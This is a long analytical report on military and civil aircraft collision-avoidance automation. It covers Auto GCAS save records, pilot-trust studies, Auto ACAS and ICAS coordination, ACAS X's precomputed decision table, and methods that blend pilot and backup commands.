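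The Gulf of Mexico event is the weakest of the three because the pilot recovered by hand after the system sounded an alert, so it does not show whether the automatic pull-up works. The Safety Center argued that the pilot was disoriented and would probably have gone below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water without the alert, which makes the event good evidence for the warning.

The F-22's preset minimum altitude makes its saves harder to judge, because the system can act while the pilot still has room to recover. Over the Pacific, the jet was descending at nearly 800 feet per second when the system acted, and its lowest point was 1,730 feet above the water. The pilot could have started the same pull about two seconds later and still missed the water. By the same calculation, the pilot over Alaska had at least about three seconds to spare, but was disoriented and partly upside down. Pulling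 on the stick without first rolling upright would have steepened the dive.

F-16 saves are more convincing because the system waits until almost the last possible moment. The Air Force recorded eight cases of G-LOC in fighters and training aircraft in fiscal year 2020, and six ended safely without Auto GCAS acting. A late trigger keeps many such harmless cases out of the count of saves. In the two Nevada cases, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late on their own.

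### Saves and flight hours

The published totals don't include flying hours, an omission Mapes also found in the Air Force's earlier study, so the rate of saves can only be estimated roughly. If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year, an assumed figure, they would have flown about 900,000 hours between September 2014 and April 2022. Twelve saves would be about one for every 75,000 hours.

The Air Force had earlier lost 87 F-16s to CFIT, nearly three a year. About two-thirds of its F-16s had Auto GCAS in 2022. At the old annual rate, that share of the fleet would have lost 14 or 15 aircraft in seven and a half years, so 12 saves is believable. The comparison is crude because the fleet's size and flying hours changed and the Air Force installed the system gradually.

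Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported that officials expected it to save 14 aircraft and ten lives over the F-16's remaining service life. The Air Force nearly reached the aircraft figure in under eight years. Either the projection was too low, or some of the pilots counted as saved would have recovered without the system.

A better test would compare CFIT losses per flight hour in aircraft with and without the system. Older F-16s with analog flight controls could have served as a comparison group, since the Air Force didn't expect to begin installing it on them until early 2022. They flew with different units and on different missions, so the comparison would need to account for those differences.

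### Where 98 percent comes from

AFRL also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from CFIT, but gives no study or calculation. The service record is much too short to establish this figure, so it is a projection, presumably from a review of old accidents.

Suppose the system prevents a fraction e of the crashes it faces. Then

chance of n saves without a failure = eⁿ

A system that was only 78 percent effective would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making 12 saves in a row, so a perfect record of 12 cannot rule out that figure at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show at the same level that the system is at least 98 percent effective, the Air Force would need about 150 genuine saves and no failures.

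### Crashes since 2014

Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 F-16s, the newer models with digital flight controls. The crashes since 2014 mostly fit that claim, but one important case is unclear.

Some fighters did not have the system. In November 2014, a contract pilot became disoriented and flew into the Gulf of Mexico. Less than a month later, Captain William Dubois lost his bearings while approaching a base in the Middle East and hit the ground. The pilot saved over the Mediterranean had known both men and wrote that introducing Auto GCAS earlier might have prevented both crashes. The Dubois crash might have been harder to prevent, because at least the 1998 version went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear.

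Taiwan had not yet fitted its F-16Vs with Auto GCAS when Captain Hsin Po-yi disappeared off its east coast in January 2026. The air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, in which case the system might not have helped. According to *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (Taipei Times, 2026), the air force planned to equip the whole fleet by the end of 2028.

Captain Durwood Jones died in Michigan in December 2020 after becoming disoriented at night in bad weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation* reported that his F-16 had no working GPS. Auto GCAS needs an accurate position, so it might not have reliably protected even a jet equipped with it in those conditions.

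The unclear case is the 2018 death of a pilot in the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team. Popular Science attributes it to G-LOC during training, the kind of accident Auto GCAS was designed to prevent, but does not say whether the aircraft had the system or whether it was on. If the system was on and within its limits, this death would be strong evidence against Price's claim.

Other losses had mechanical or electrical causes. An F-16C crashed in South Korea in 2023 after partially losing power (Cohen, 2024, *Power outage downed US F-16 jet in 2023 crash in South Korea*). Automatic ground avoidance needs a working aircraft, so it offers little protection against such failures. On September 22, 2026, Altman (2026) reported another F-16 crash, at Spangdahlem in Germany, in *USAF F-16 Crashes At Spangdahlem Air Base In Germany*. That crash is too recent for its cause to count as evidence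 for or against the system.

Controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths but 26 percent of aircraft losses, according to Lockheed Martin. A pilot whose engine fails usually has time to eject, but one who doesn't realize the aircraft is about to hit the ground does not. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of all losses to ground collisions, but that figure may include midair collisions, which the lab puts at 24 percent.

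### The F-35

The F-35 uses a terrain map, like the F-16. In 2015, Air Force Magazine predicted that the F-35 would receive Auto GCAS around 2024, but installation on Air Force F-35As began in July 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Life Saving Anti-Collision Software Integrated Into First F-35s* (2019) described this as seven years ahead of schedule. In June 2019, an F-35C flew low through West Virginia to check for false collision warnings, according to NAVAIR's *Auto-GCAS team integrates life-saving system on F-35, wins Collier trophy*.

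By 2021, 98 percent of the F-35s in the Air Force and Air National Guard had the system. The F-35 program office expects it to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200 aircraft.

The Air Force's April 2022 count included no F-35 saves. This is weak evidence about whether the system works, because 26 collisions over fifty years would average about one every two years for a complete fleet, and the fleet was far from complete.

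Auto GCAS also can't prevent an F-35 crash caused by a fault in the aircraft. In December 2022, an F-35B pilot ejected on a runway in Texas. *Pentagon grounds some F-35s after ejection on Texas runway* (Losey, 2022) reported that a fuel tube failure might have caused the accident.

### ATAWS on the older Hornet

The Marine Corps wanted similar protection for its F/A-18A to D Hornets after several fatal crashes between 2010 and 2016. The result is the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System (ATAWS), which adds an automatic recovery to the Hornet's existing ground warnings.

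In *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, Briggs (2026) explains that the computer uses the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude and a terrain map to predict a collision, then gives visual and spoken warnings. If the pilot misses them all, ATAWS levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude.

This order gives an alert pilot a chance to act first, but it usually requires earlier warnings or leaves less room for the automatic recovery.

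ATAWS can't move the Hornet's manual throttles, so it can't slow the aircraft to shorten the recovery from a steep dive at full power, or add power in a slow climb away from rising ground. The F-16's Auto GCAS has the same limitation.

Two Navy test squadrons flew 64 flights between 2023 and 2025, covering 177 planned test points:

- 32 flights tested the system's response to different dives and recoveries.
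- 16 flights over flat desert and mountains looked for unwanted warnings and recoveries.
- 16 flights over seven weeks tested full performance, with pilots making hard maneuvers and shallow strafing runs.

The aircraft behaved as the simulator had predicted, and the teams found only minor anomalies, none of which required a design change. This is good evidence that the recovery works, but the evidence on nuisance activations is weaker. Even if none of the 16 flights that tested for them had produced one, the true rate could still be as high as about one in six such flights.

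The Navy planned to begin installing ATAWS in 2026. That June, a Marine Corps pilot ejected from an F/A-18 near Rimrock Lake in Washington State and later told a deputy, "I went through the trees." Scripps News' *Video shows aftermath of non-combat military crash; pilot walks away after ejecting* does not say whether the jet had ATAWS, so the crash is not yet evidence for or against the system.

### Super Hornets and Growlers

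The Navy's newer F/A-18E/F Super Hornet and its electronic warfare version, the EA-18G Growler, warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground but do not recover automatically. Congress called for safety improvements to these aircraft in the fiscal year 2019 defense law, but the Navy took little action for years. In October 2024, a Growler hit the ground near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both people on board.

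The Navy later acknowledged in budget documents that Auto GCAS "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps" over two decades. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* reported that the Navy requested $18 million for the work in fiscal year 2026. In November 2025, the Navy began looking for a company to redesign the software in the aircraft's digital map and flight control computers around a new ATAWS module. Briggs writes that the newer jets might also let the system control the throttles.

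By September 2026, the Navy was preparing to install Auto GCAS on its F/A-18E/Fs and EA-18s, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The Air Force had begun fitting the system to its F-16s twelve years earlier.

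## What fighter pilots thought of it, 2012 to 2026

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, so the number of lives it saves depends partly on how many leave it on, which nobody could be sure of before it entered service. According to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives.

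From 2012 to 2014, Nhut Ho, a professor of mechanical engineering at California State University, Northridge, led a study of what made people trust or distrust the system. His team worked with NASA and the Air Force Flight Test Center, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The researchers were concerned about two opposite mistakes. One, which they call disuse, is turning the system off for fear of an unwanted pull-up and so losing useful protection. The other, which they call misuse, is flying lower in the belief that the system will always pull up in time, a kind of reliance its designers never intended.

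### Engineers and test pilots

Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers who had worked on Auto GCAS and interviewed 12 of them. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots aged 28 to 65 who had all flown with the system. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. Because very little research existed on how test pilots think, the researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals.

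In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues looked more closely at why the test pilots trusted Auto GCAS. Their interviews came from the same project, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

The absence of needless pull-ups mattered most. Pilots told the researchers that the system did not act sooner than they would have. They also liked the maneuver because it rolls the wings level and pulls hard, as they are trained to do. A pilot who recognizes the maneuver is probably also less likely to fight it. The test pilots had also seen the system work repeatedly, and the chevrons on the head-up display let them anticipate when it would act.

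Squadron pilots get the same late activation and maneuver as the test pilots, but most will never see a recovery unless their training includes a demonstration. They also don't know the people who built the system. Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers, and some said this trust had made them trust Auto GCAS before they flew with it. The engineers, who did not fly, said they were especially meticulous because they felt responsible for the lives of the people testing their work.

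The test pilots and engineers both described their attitude as healthy skepticism, which meant withholding trust until the test results justified it. To measure this, the researchers gave them a graph with the system's capability on one axis, their trust in it on the other, and a diagonal line where the two matched. Eleven test pilots marked where they had started and where they were at the time of the study. Most began well below the line and ended just under it, and the engineers showed a similar pattern.

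The graph shows that trust grew with experience, but it is poor evidence that the final level of trust was right, because the pilots estimated the system's capability themselves. A pilot who overestimated the system and trusted it accordingly would still have put a mark on the line.

About 65 percent of the test pilots chose level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale as the highest they would accept for Auto GCAS, and most of the engineers had chosen it too. When asked to guess the pilots' answer, 46 percent of the engineers said level 7, more than chose any other level. Niedober and colleagues saw this as a sign that the engineers understood their users, but it is a modest one because more than half guessed wrong.

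Notably, the pilots accepted a machine that takes the controls without their permission. But they had spent years helping to develop it, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive.

### Pride, rumors and generations

Some test pilots thought that Auto GCAS would be good for other pilots but that they would not need it themselves. Koltai and colleagues link this belief to the confidence that fighter pilots need in combat, and warn that the belief could lead pilots to leave the system off. It is particularly unhelpful for G-LOC and disorientation, which can affect a skilled pilot with little warning.

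Some decision makers still thought that good pilots did not crash and therefore had no use for Auto GCAS, and this belief affected funding. The researchers even heard the phrase "CFIT weeds out the weak". Combat equipment also often had a higher funding priority than safety equipment, so supporters presented Auto GCAS as improving both combat capability and safety. Test pilots said they were more likely to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

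Rumors further damaged the reputation of Auto GCAS. One rumor, that the system didn't work, came from the crash of an aircraft that wasn't equipped with it. Some pilots who believed they had flown with Auto GCAS had used a different system, an easy mistake because the military had fielded several with similar names and acronyms.

The test pilots also thought that age made a difference. They contrasted an older generation that flew by feel with a younger "Nintendo" generation that had grown up with automation. The researchers noticed at test pilot conferences that older pilots put more emphasis on relying on the pilot. An age difference is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly one group's opinion of another. A few pilots suggested that air forces with a more conformist culture would accept the system more readily. The evidence for this is weaker still, because all 15 pilots were born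 in the United States and the team was unable to recruit any from abroad.

### A survey of 142 squadron pilots

After Auto GCAS entered service, Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed 142 operational Air Force fighter pilots online for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016). These pilots had played no part in building the system. The researchers asked about their attitudes toward it and measured several psychological factors that might explain those attitudes.

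The pilot's characteristics, what the pilot had learned about the system, and the situation all predicted trust. This agrees with earlier research on trust in automation, most of which took place in laboratories. A survey of 142 people can reliably detect factors that account for at least 5 percent of the differences in trust (a correlation of about 0.23 or more), but it could easily miss weaker ones. Because the pilots answered all the questions at one time, the survey also cannot show whether a favorable view of the system's performance produced trust or trust produced the favorable view.

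About 12 percent of the pilots, or roughly 17, reported experiencing an activation. That is too few for a good comparison with the other 125. The comparison could reliably detect a difference in average trust only if it were at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a survey of this kind.

By August 2016, a month after the survey's publication, Auto GCAS had saved only four pilots in the Air Force. At least 13 of the 17 activations that pilots reported in the survey were therefore not counted as saves, assuming the pilots remembered correctly and had not confused Auto GCAS with another system. Some may have been deliberate demonstrations, and others may have been recoveries that the pilot was about to make anyway. The rest would be nuisance or false activations. An account of each would have tested the designers' promise of a nuisance-free system much better than the 141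 hours of test flying before it entered service.

*Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* used the technology acceptance model, a theory from the 1980s about why office workers adopt or reject computer software. In its basic form, the theory is that people intend to use a technology if they think it is useful and easy to use, and that ease of use also makes it seem more useful. The sample was also 142 pilots, so both papers probably analyzed the same answers and should count as one survey.

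The model fits Auto GCAS awkwardly. Pilots accept the system by leaving it switched on, whereas office workers accept a program by opening and using it. Ease of use matters less because Auto GCAS works without pilot input. Its usefulness is also hard for pilots to judge from experience, since it may never visibly act during their careers.

### The first year of the field study

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported the first year of an interview study of F-16 pilots in service. The researchers asked how the pilots' opinions had formed and changed, how well they understood the system, what they thought of the displays, what stories they had heard and whether they flew differently.

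The pilots generally liked Auto GCAS. Like the test pilots, they were skeptical at first but trusted the system more as it performed reliably and saved lives. Each save can persuade many pilots besides the one who experienced it. The ASASI presentation also lists visibility, extensive interviews with pilots, and a design that engineers revised in stages among the things that built trust.

The stories that rescued pilots can tell other squadrons are a reasonable basis for trust, but they are one-sided, because a pilot whom the system fails to save probably cannot report the failure. Nuisance activations may also be less memorable. A pilot who hears only about the saves could therefore trust the system too much.

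When something went wrong, the pilots tended to blame the hardware. This protected their trust in the design, because a broken component can be replaced and is little evidence of whether the system makes good decisions. They were right to blame the hardware if it was at fault, but doing so would have kept their trust too high if the real cause was a mistake in the software or the map. Whatever the cause, a pilot who needed a recovery while the system was out of order would not get one.

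Ho and colleagues unexpectedly found that activations did not harm pilots' reputations. A rescued pilot might have been embarrassed and tempted to blame the machine for interfering if the people around them believed that only weak pilots hit the ground. If pilots can admit to an activation without losing respect, they are more likely to report it, which gives engineers better data and other pilots more accurate information.

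The other surprise was that the pilots' comments suggested the display cue showing an approaching activation could change how they flew on operations. Test pilots had already argued about this.

The researchers concluded that pilots trusted the system appropriately. That fairly describes what the pilots said, but one year is a short time to judge it. Reliance tends to develop once a system is routine, and a pilot who has known it since flight school may be less skeptical than one who remembers flying without it. The Air Force planned to continue the field study for four years, and the later years would be more informative about reliance than the first.

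### Research on other automatic systems

Later research has extended these questions to aircraft that do much more of the flying. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) is a case study of how trust changed during tests of an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. This is closer to everyday autopilot use than to Auto GCAS, because a pilot who works with an autonomous aircraft for hours has many chances to see it succeed or fail. A fighter pilot may have to decide whether to trust Auto GCAS without ever having seen it act.

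*Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* is more relevant to fighter pilots. It reports interviews with 13 pilots, most of them with military experience, about cockpit systems that would actively help a disoriented pilot. Opinions varied widely. Two participants who had flown light aircraft thought private pilots would be more open to such help. One of them pointed out that a light aircraft has no ejection seat, so a pilot who doesn't recover in time has no other way out.

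The other had flown aircraft that could not recover from a spin and said, "knowing that I flew more conservatively". This is one person's recollection, but if pilots are more careful when they know they cannot be rescued, they may be less careful when they know Auto GCAS can rescue them, which is the worry about the system.

### Do pilots fly closer to the ground?

Three of the 15 test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that having Auto GCAS would change the way they flew. One said he had flown lower, and more comfortably, because of it. If the 15 had been a random sample of all fighter pilots, the share who would change their flying could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

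The chevrons make this easier, because a pilot can use them to judge how low the aircraft can go, but they also let a careful pilot pull up before the system does. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use typically wanted them on.

Not everyone would call flying lower a misuse, because it can hide an aircraft from enemy radar in combat. The system's supporters had also promised the Air Force that it would improve combat performance as well as safety. But Lyons and colleagues point out that engineers designed the system assuming pilots would fly as they did before they had it. A pilot who deliberately uses up the safety margin is flying under different conditions from those in which the engineers tested the system.

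A simple calculation shows how much riskier pilots would have to become to cancel the benefit. If e is again the fraction of crashes that Auto GCAS prevents, and overconfidence multiplies the number of potential crashes by k, then

crashes with the system ÷ crashes without it = k (1 − e)

If the system prevents a fraction e of crashes, its benefit disappears when pilots get into 1/(1 − e) times as many dangerous situations. That is ten times as many if the system prevents 90 percent of crashes, and 50 times as many if it prevents 98 percent. Even at 78 percent, a rate that 12 saves without a failure cannot rule out, pilots would have to get into about four and a half times as many.

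The margin is smaller if pilots keep their new habits when the system isn't protecting them, for example after losing GPS or moving to an aircraft without it. If the system is unavailable for a tenth of their flying and 98 percent effective the rest of the time, it prevents only about 88 percent of crashes. Pilots would then cancel its benefit by getting into eight and a half times as many dangerous situations, rather than 50 times as many. That would still be a very large change in behavior, so relying on the system could reduce its benefit but is unlikely to make fighters more dangerous overall.

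A rough check against the service record makes a large increase in risk-taking with Auto GCAS unlikely, but not impossible. At the old accident rate, the F-16s with the system would have had 14 or 15 ground collisions by April 2022, and the Air Force counted 12 saves. If pilots had been getting into twice as much danger, those aircraft should have had nearly 30 saves and crashes combined. Many of the saves also involved G-LOC or disorientation, which do not appear to result from pilots deliberately testing the limits. However, changes in missions and training may have made ground collisions rarer, which would hide an increase caused by the system.

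The save count and the interviews could easily have missed a smaller change. Pilots may not notice that they have gradually started flying lower, and those who break a minimum altitude rule have a good reason not to tell a researcher. People who volunteer to talk about a safety system may also be more careful than those who don't. These problems would all make reliance look rarer than it is. With so few activations, the interviews also can't show whether being rescued makes a pilot more cautious or more confident.

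Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment that would give only some pilots the chevrons and compare how much each group's altitude changed from its starting level. This would isolate the effect of the display, which interviews cannot do. However, pilots in both groups might fly lower than they would in a real jet, because a simulator crash would not kill them.

Recorded flight data would show more convincingly whether pilots rely on Auto GCAS. The Air Force installed the system gradually, so analysts could compare the same pilots on similar missions before and after their squadron received it, with squadrons still waiting for it as a control group. The best measure would be how often pilots let their available reaction time fall below a set limit, such as three seconds, because that time depends on speed, dive angle and terrain as well as height. If this happened more often after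 installation, and only in the squadrons that had the system, it would be strong evidence that pilots were relying on it.

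## Automatic avoidance of other aircraft and newer control methods, 2003 to 2026

Auto GCAS compares a recovery path with a map that the pilot loaded before takeoff. The map cannot show other aircraft, so a computer has to find them in flight, and they may turn a second later. Midair collisions destroyed an average of one U.S. Air Force F-16 a year, according to Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, and they remained a danger after Auto GCAS had prevented most ground collisions.

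Two aircraft must also escape in compatible directions. If they meet head-on and both climb, they may still collide. Avoiding collisions is harder for fighters because they fly in close formation and pass near each other in practice dogfights, so a system that reacted to distance alone would constantly interrupt them. Steve Markman, who directed the flight tests of an automatic system for fighters, said in a Lockheed Martin (2003) press release that his team had learned early on that air collisions were a much more complex problem than ground collisions.

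### How Auto ACAS chooses an escape

The United States and Sweden developed the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) between 2000 and 2004. Penney, a journalist, put the program's cost at $12 million. *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance System for Air Combat Maneuvering* (Sundqvist and Persson, 2002) describes the method used by the Swedish manufacturer Saab.

Each aircraft's computer predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an escape maneuver now. This is much easier than predicting what the pilot will do next, because the flight controls always fly an escape the same way. The computer then reserves a tube of space around the path, wide enough to cover the wingspan and any errors in the measured position and predicted path. It sends the path and the tube's width to the other aircraft's computer over a radio data link.

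The computers choose the escape directions that keep the two aircraft farthest apart at their closest point. While there is enough room between the claimed spaces, each computer only stores its latest escape maneuver. When there is no longer enough room, both aircraft fly their stored maneuvers.

Messages between the two aircraft arrive 0.1 to 0.5 seconds late. Each escape path therefore begins with 0.3 seconds of predicted ordinary flight, and each message includes the time the computer produced it. Both computers can then compare data from the same moment and begin their escapes together.

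Saab simulated four encounters with a position uncertainty of 24 meters and escapes of up to 5.5 g.

| Encounter | Distance when the escape began | Length of escape | Miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, both at Mach 0.8 | 1,050 m | 2.0 s | 69 m |
| Crossing, both at Mach 0.8 | 770 m | 2.2 s | 44 m |
| Overtaking, Mach 0.8 and 0.6 | 170 m | 1.8 s | 61 m |
| Both in 9 g turns | 600 m | 1.8 s | 100 m |

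At the simulated altitude, Mach 0.8 is about 260 meters per second, so the head-on aircraft were closing at about 520 meters per second. They began to escape about two seconds before they would have collided, far later than an airliner would receive a resolution advisory (RA). Both aircraft rolled to the right, which took them in opposite directions because they were facing each other.

When Saab repeated the encounters with the aircraft offset by more than 45 meters, the system did not act. It intervenes late enough to be usable in a dogfight, but this leaves little room for a position error larger than it is designed to allow for.

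### When the data link fails

An antenna can lose contact when a wing or the fuselage blocks it, which is most likely in hard maneuvers. As the aircraft get closer, each computer limits how quickly its escape direction can change, so that the last path received should still be nearly right if the messages stop. The computer also enlarges the space it claims for an aircraft that has stopped sending messages, in case that aircraft has turned.

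Poor navigation data also enlarges the claimed space. The larger spaces keep some protection, but they make the system act earlier, so a bad link probably causes more nuisance activations. If another important sensor fails just before an escape, the computer uses its latest prediction for four seconds and then shuts the system down. If the sensor fails at any other time, the system shuts down immediately and stops sending messages.

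Auto ACAS does not maneuver aircraft flying in formation away from each other. If they get so close that the computers can't reliably determine which is on which side, the system switches off completely for those aircraft, because an escape might roll one into the other. Any other aircraft that approaches the formation then has to do all the maneuvering. Auto GCAS has the same order of priorities, with not causing harm ranked above preventing a collision.

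### From simulated targets to real ones

In June 2002, eight Swedish and American pilots flew 150 simulator runs, and Auto ACAS prevented every collision. A year later, five pilots made 287 test runs in an F-16 over six flights. A ground station sent data about simulated targets to the aircraft, so that a failure could not kill anyone.

Two real F-16s first tested the system together on August 7, 2003. They approached each other repeatedly, and the system separated them every time without pilot input, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*. The engineers had set a large miss distance and planned to reduce it gradually. The flight showed that two computers could coordinate an escape in the air, but the large distance made the test much easier than one at the few hundred feet intended for normal use.

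Major James Less, one of the test pilots, expected fighter pilots to accept the system because anyone who experienced an activation would know that it had "probably just saved his life". That would be true only if nuisance activations were very rare.

### The combined system and its missing link

A maneuver to avoid another aircraft can steer a fighter into a hillside, so the two fighter systems have to work together. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) combined them as the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS). Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, calls it the first fully automatic system of its kind for combat aircraft. The National Interest's *The U.S. Air Force Wants to Make Deadly Supersonic Mid-Air Crashes History* reported 19 flights with two aircraft and one with three. The system could also use radar to look for aircraft that lacked the data link.

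AFRL completed a successful flight test program for Auto ICAS in 2017. Program manager Amy Burns later said that the system was ready for service except for its data link. The link used in the tests was not suitable for operations, and the Air Force had no replacement that was both fast enough and encrypted.

Kevin Price of AFRL said that the link must update each aircraft's position at least 20 times a second, and ideally 40, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. and UK Are Developing Collision Avoidance Tech for the F-35* (2025). Frequent updates limit the error in an aircraft's predicted position when it turns. If a fighter starts a 9 g turn just after sending its position, the error after t seconds is roughly ½ × 9g × t². With one update a second, it can reach 44 meters, about as large as the 45-meter offset at which Saab's simulated aircraft passed without an escape maneuver. With 20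 updates a second, it reaches only 11 centimeters, and even if ten messages in a row are lost, it is about 11 meters.

The Pentagon projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 F-16s and F-35s, eight pilots and $2.2 billion by 2040. That is close to one aircraft a year, the F-16's historical rate of midair losses. The projection may be too high because, according to Price, the F-16 had had no such loss since 2016.

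AFRL and the British Ministry of Defence have also been developing a related system for the F-35, Collision Avoidance Manual Deconfliction, and splitting the cost equally. Britain wanted to reduce the risk of an F-35 hitting an airliner. This system leaves the maneuver to the pilot. It was being tested in July 2025, but military and civilian aircraft still had no common data link, and the F-35 program had postponed the system beyond its next major upgrade, Block 4. Automatic air collision avoidance has been in development for more than twenty years but does not have the service record of Auto GCAS.

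### ACAS X and its table of costs

Airliners fly farther apart and maneuver more gently than fighters, so a slower data link is enough. The main difficulty for airliners has been unnecessary RAs. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that TCAS consists of many "if this, then that" rules, and that changing one can affect safety and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. In the early 2010s, the FAA began supporting a replacement for TCAS, ACAS X, which looks up its commands in a table that engineers compute in advance.

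For vertical commands, the table covers combinations of the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous command, and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally. The engineers assign a very large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA.

A computer fills in the table backward, using a technique called dynamic programming. It starts at the moment of closest approach, when it is clear which positions are collisions. It then moves back one step at a time, calculating the expected penalty for each command and allowing for random movements by the other aircraft, until it has covered the whole encounter.

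A single calculation can balance safety against nuisance alerts. Suppose, using invented figures, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 and issuing an RA carries a penalty of 50. If waiting leaves a 0.3 percent chance of collision and climbing now leaves 0.1 percent, the expected penalty is 30 for waiting and 60 for climbing, so the system issues no RA. If waiting instead leaves a 2 percent chance, its expected penalty is 200, and the system commands a climb.

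In flight, sensor errors make the aircraft's exact positions uncertain, so ACAS X averages each command's penalty over several likely positions and picks the command with the lowest average. When another aircraft is at nearly the same altitude but still some time away, ACAS X may wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

The table also allows for the pilot's delay, which the engineers modeled as random. An autopilot with a short and predictable delay would remove much of this uncertainty, so engineers could probably compute a table that issues RAs later and less often. Airlines would then have to be sure that the autopilot was on, or that the pilot could respond just as quickly.

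ACAS X coordinates with other aircraft the same way TCAS does, so old and new equipment can work together. The aircraft with the lower transponder address selects its maneuver first and sends the other an instruction not to climb or not to descend.

The developers tested the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in 279 scripted encounters and then for nine months in ordinary US operations, and adjusted it further based on the results. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the standards organization RTCA accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS on September 20, 2018. ACAS Xa issues the same set of vertical commands as TCAS, so an autopilot mode like Airbus's should in principle be able to fly them.

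### Who may let the machine respond?

Many unmanned aircraft can't climb as fast as an airliner, so the versions of ACAS X for them, including ACAS Xu, use gentler climbs and descents and add turns.

Automatic response matters more for remotely piloted aircraft, because the pilot's commands cross a radio link that may be slow or fail. The equipment EUROCONTROL describes for them flies the avoidance maneuver itself if the pilot doesn't respond. Afterward, the aircraft may also have to return to its route by itself without causing another conflict. Katz and colleagues describe this as ongoing work.

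For crewed airliners, regulators require the collision avoidance equipment but not the automatic response. US rules cover turbine-powered aircraft with more than 30 seats or a maximum takeoff weight above 15,000 kilograms, and the international threshold is 19 seats or 5,700 kilograms. Crews must follow RAs but can fly them by hand. EASA's approval of the Airbus autopilot mode and RTCA's guidance for other manufacturers allow an automatic response.

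Airbus installs the mode on new aircraft and urges airlines to activate it on older ones, but does not oblige them to. This is the nearest thing to a proposal to make automatic response the default.

The best argument for automating the response to TCAS is how much depends on that response. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut collision risk by a factor of about eight when one aircraft had it, and about 62 when both had it and followed its commands. Much of the benefit of equipping both aircraft is lost if a crew ignores its RA or responds badly.

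The case for a compulsory refit is weaker because collisions between airliners are already rare. Jet transports have roughly one midair collision every 650 million flight hours, or one every eight or nine years at 75 million hours a year. Automatic response would not have prevented the most recent one, the January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an Army helicopter in Washington, D.C., which killed 67 people. It happened at about 300 feet, where TCAS does not issue RAs, so an autopilot would have had no command to follow.

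Small private and business aircraft in the United States collide about once every 4 million flight hours, or 160 times as often as airliners. Many have no collision avoidance equipment, so giving them just a good warning system would probably prevent more collisions than automating avoidance maneuvers in airliners.

### From switching to blending

Like Auto GCAS, Auto ACAS is a form of run-time assurance, in which a monitor can activate a backup. The monitor has to intervene before the aircraft reaches a safety limit, while the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time.

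The two fighter systems switch control from the pilot to the backup all at once. This suits an emergency that lasts two seconds and may never happen in a pilot's career, but it works much less well when a pilot wants to fly along a limit, because the system would keep taking control and handing it back.

Newer designs change the pilot's command only as much as safety requires. The simulated F-16 controller by Altunkaya and Özkol does this by searching for the safe command closest to the pilot's. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, present a method called Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with the backup's and needs no search:

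command = (1 − w) × pilot command + w × backup command

The weight w depends on a safety margin m. To find m, the computer predicts what would happen if the backup took over now and measures how close the aircraft would come to any limit. It also checks that the aircraft would finish the maneuver in a safe state. Then

w = e^(−βm)

where β is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the limits, w is almost zero and the pilot has nearly full control. As m shrinks to zero, w rises to 1 and only the backup flies the aircraft. If m falls below zero, w stays at 1.

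Suppose an aircraft is in a shallow dive toward an altitude floor. The pilot commands 0.5 g, which would steepen the dive, and the backup commands 2 g. The results below assume a β of 0.005 per foot.

| Margin m | Weight w | Command |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | 0.01 | 0.51 g |
| 500 feet | 0.08 | 0.62 g |
| 220 feet | 0.33 | 1.0 g |
| 100 feet | 0.61 | 1.4 g |
| 0 feet | 1.00 | 2.0 g |

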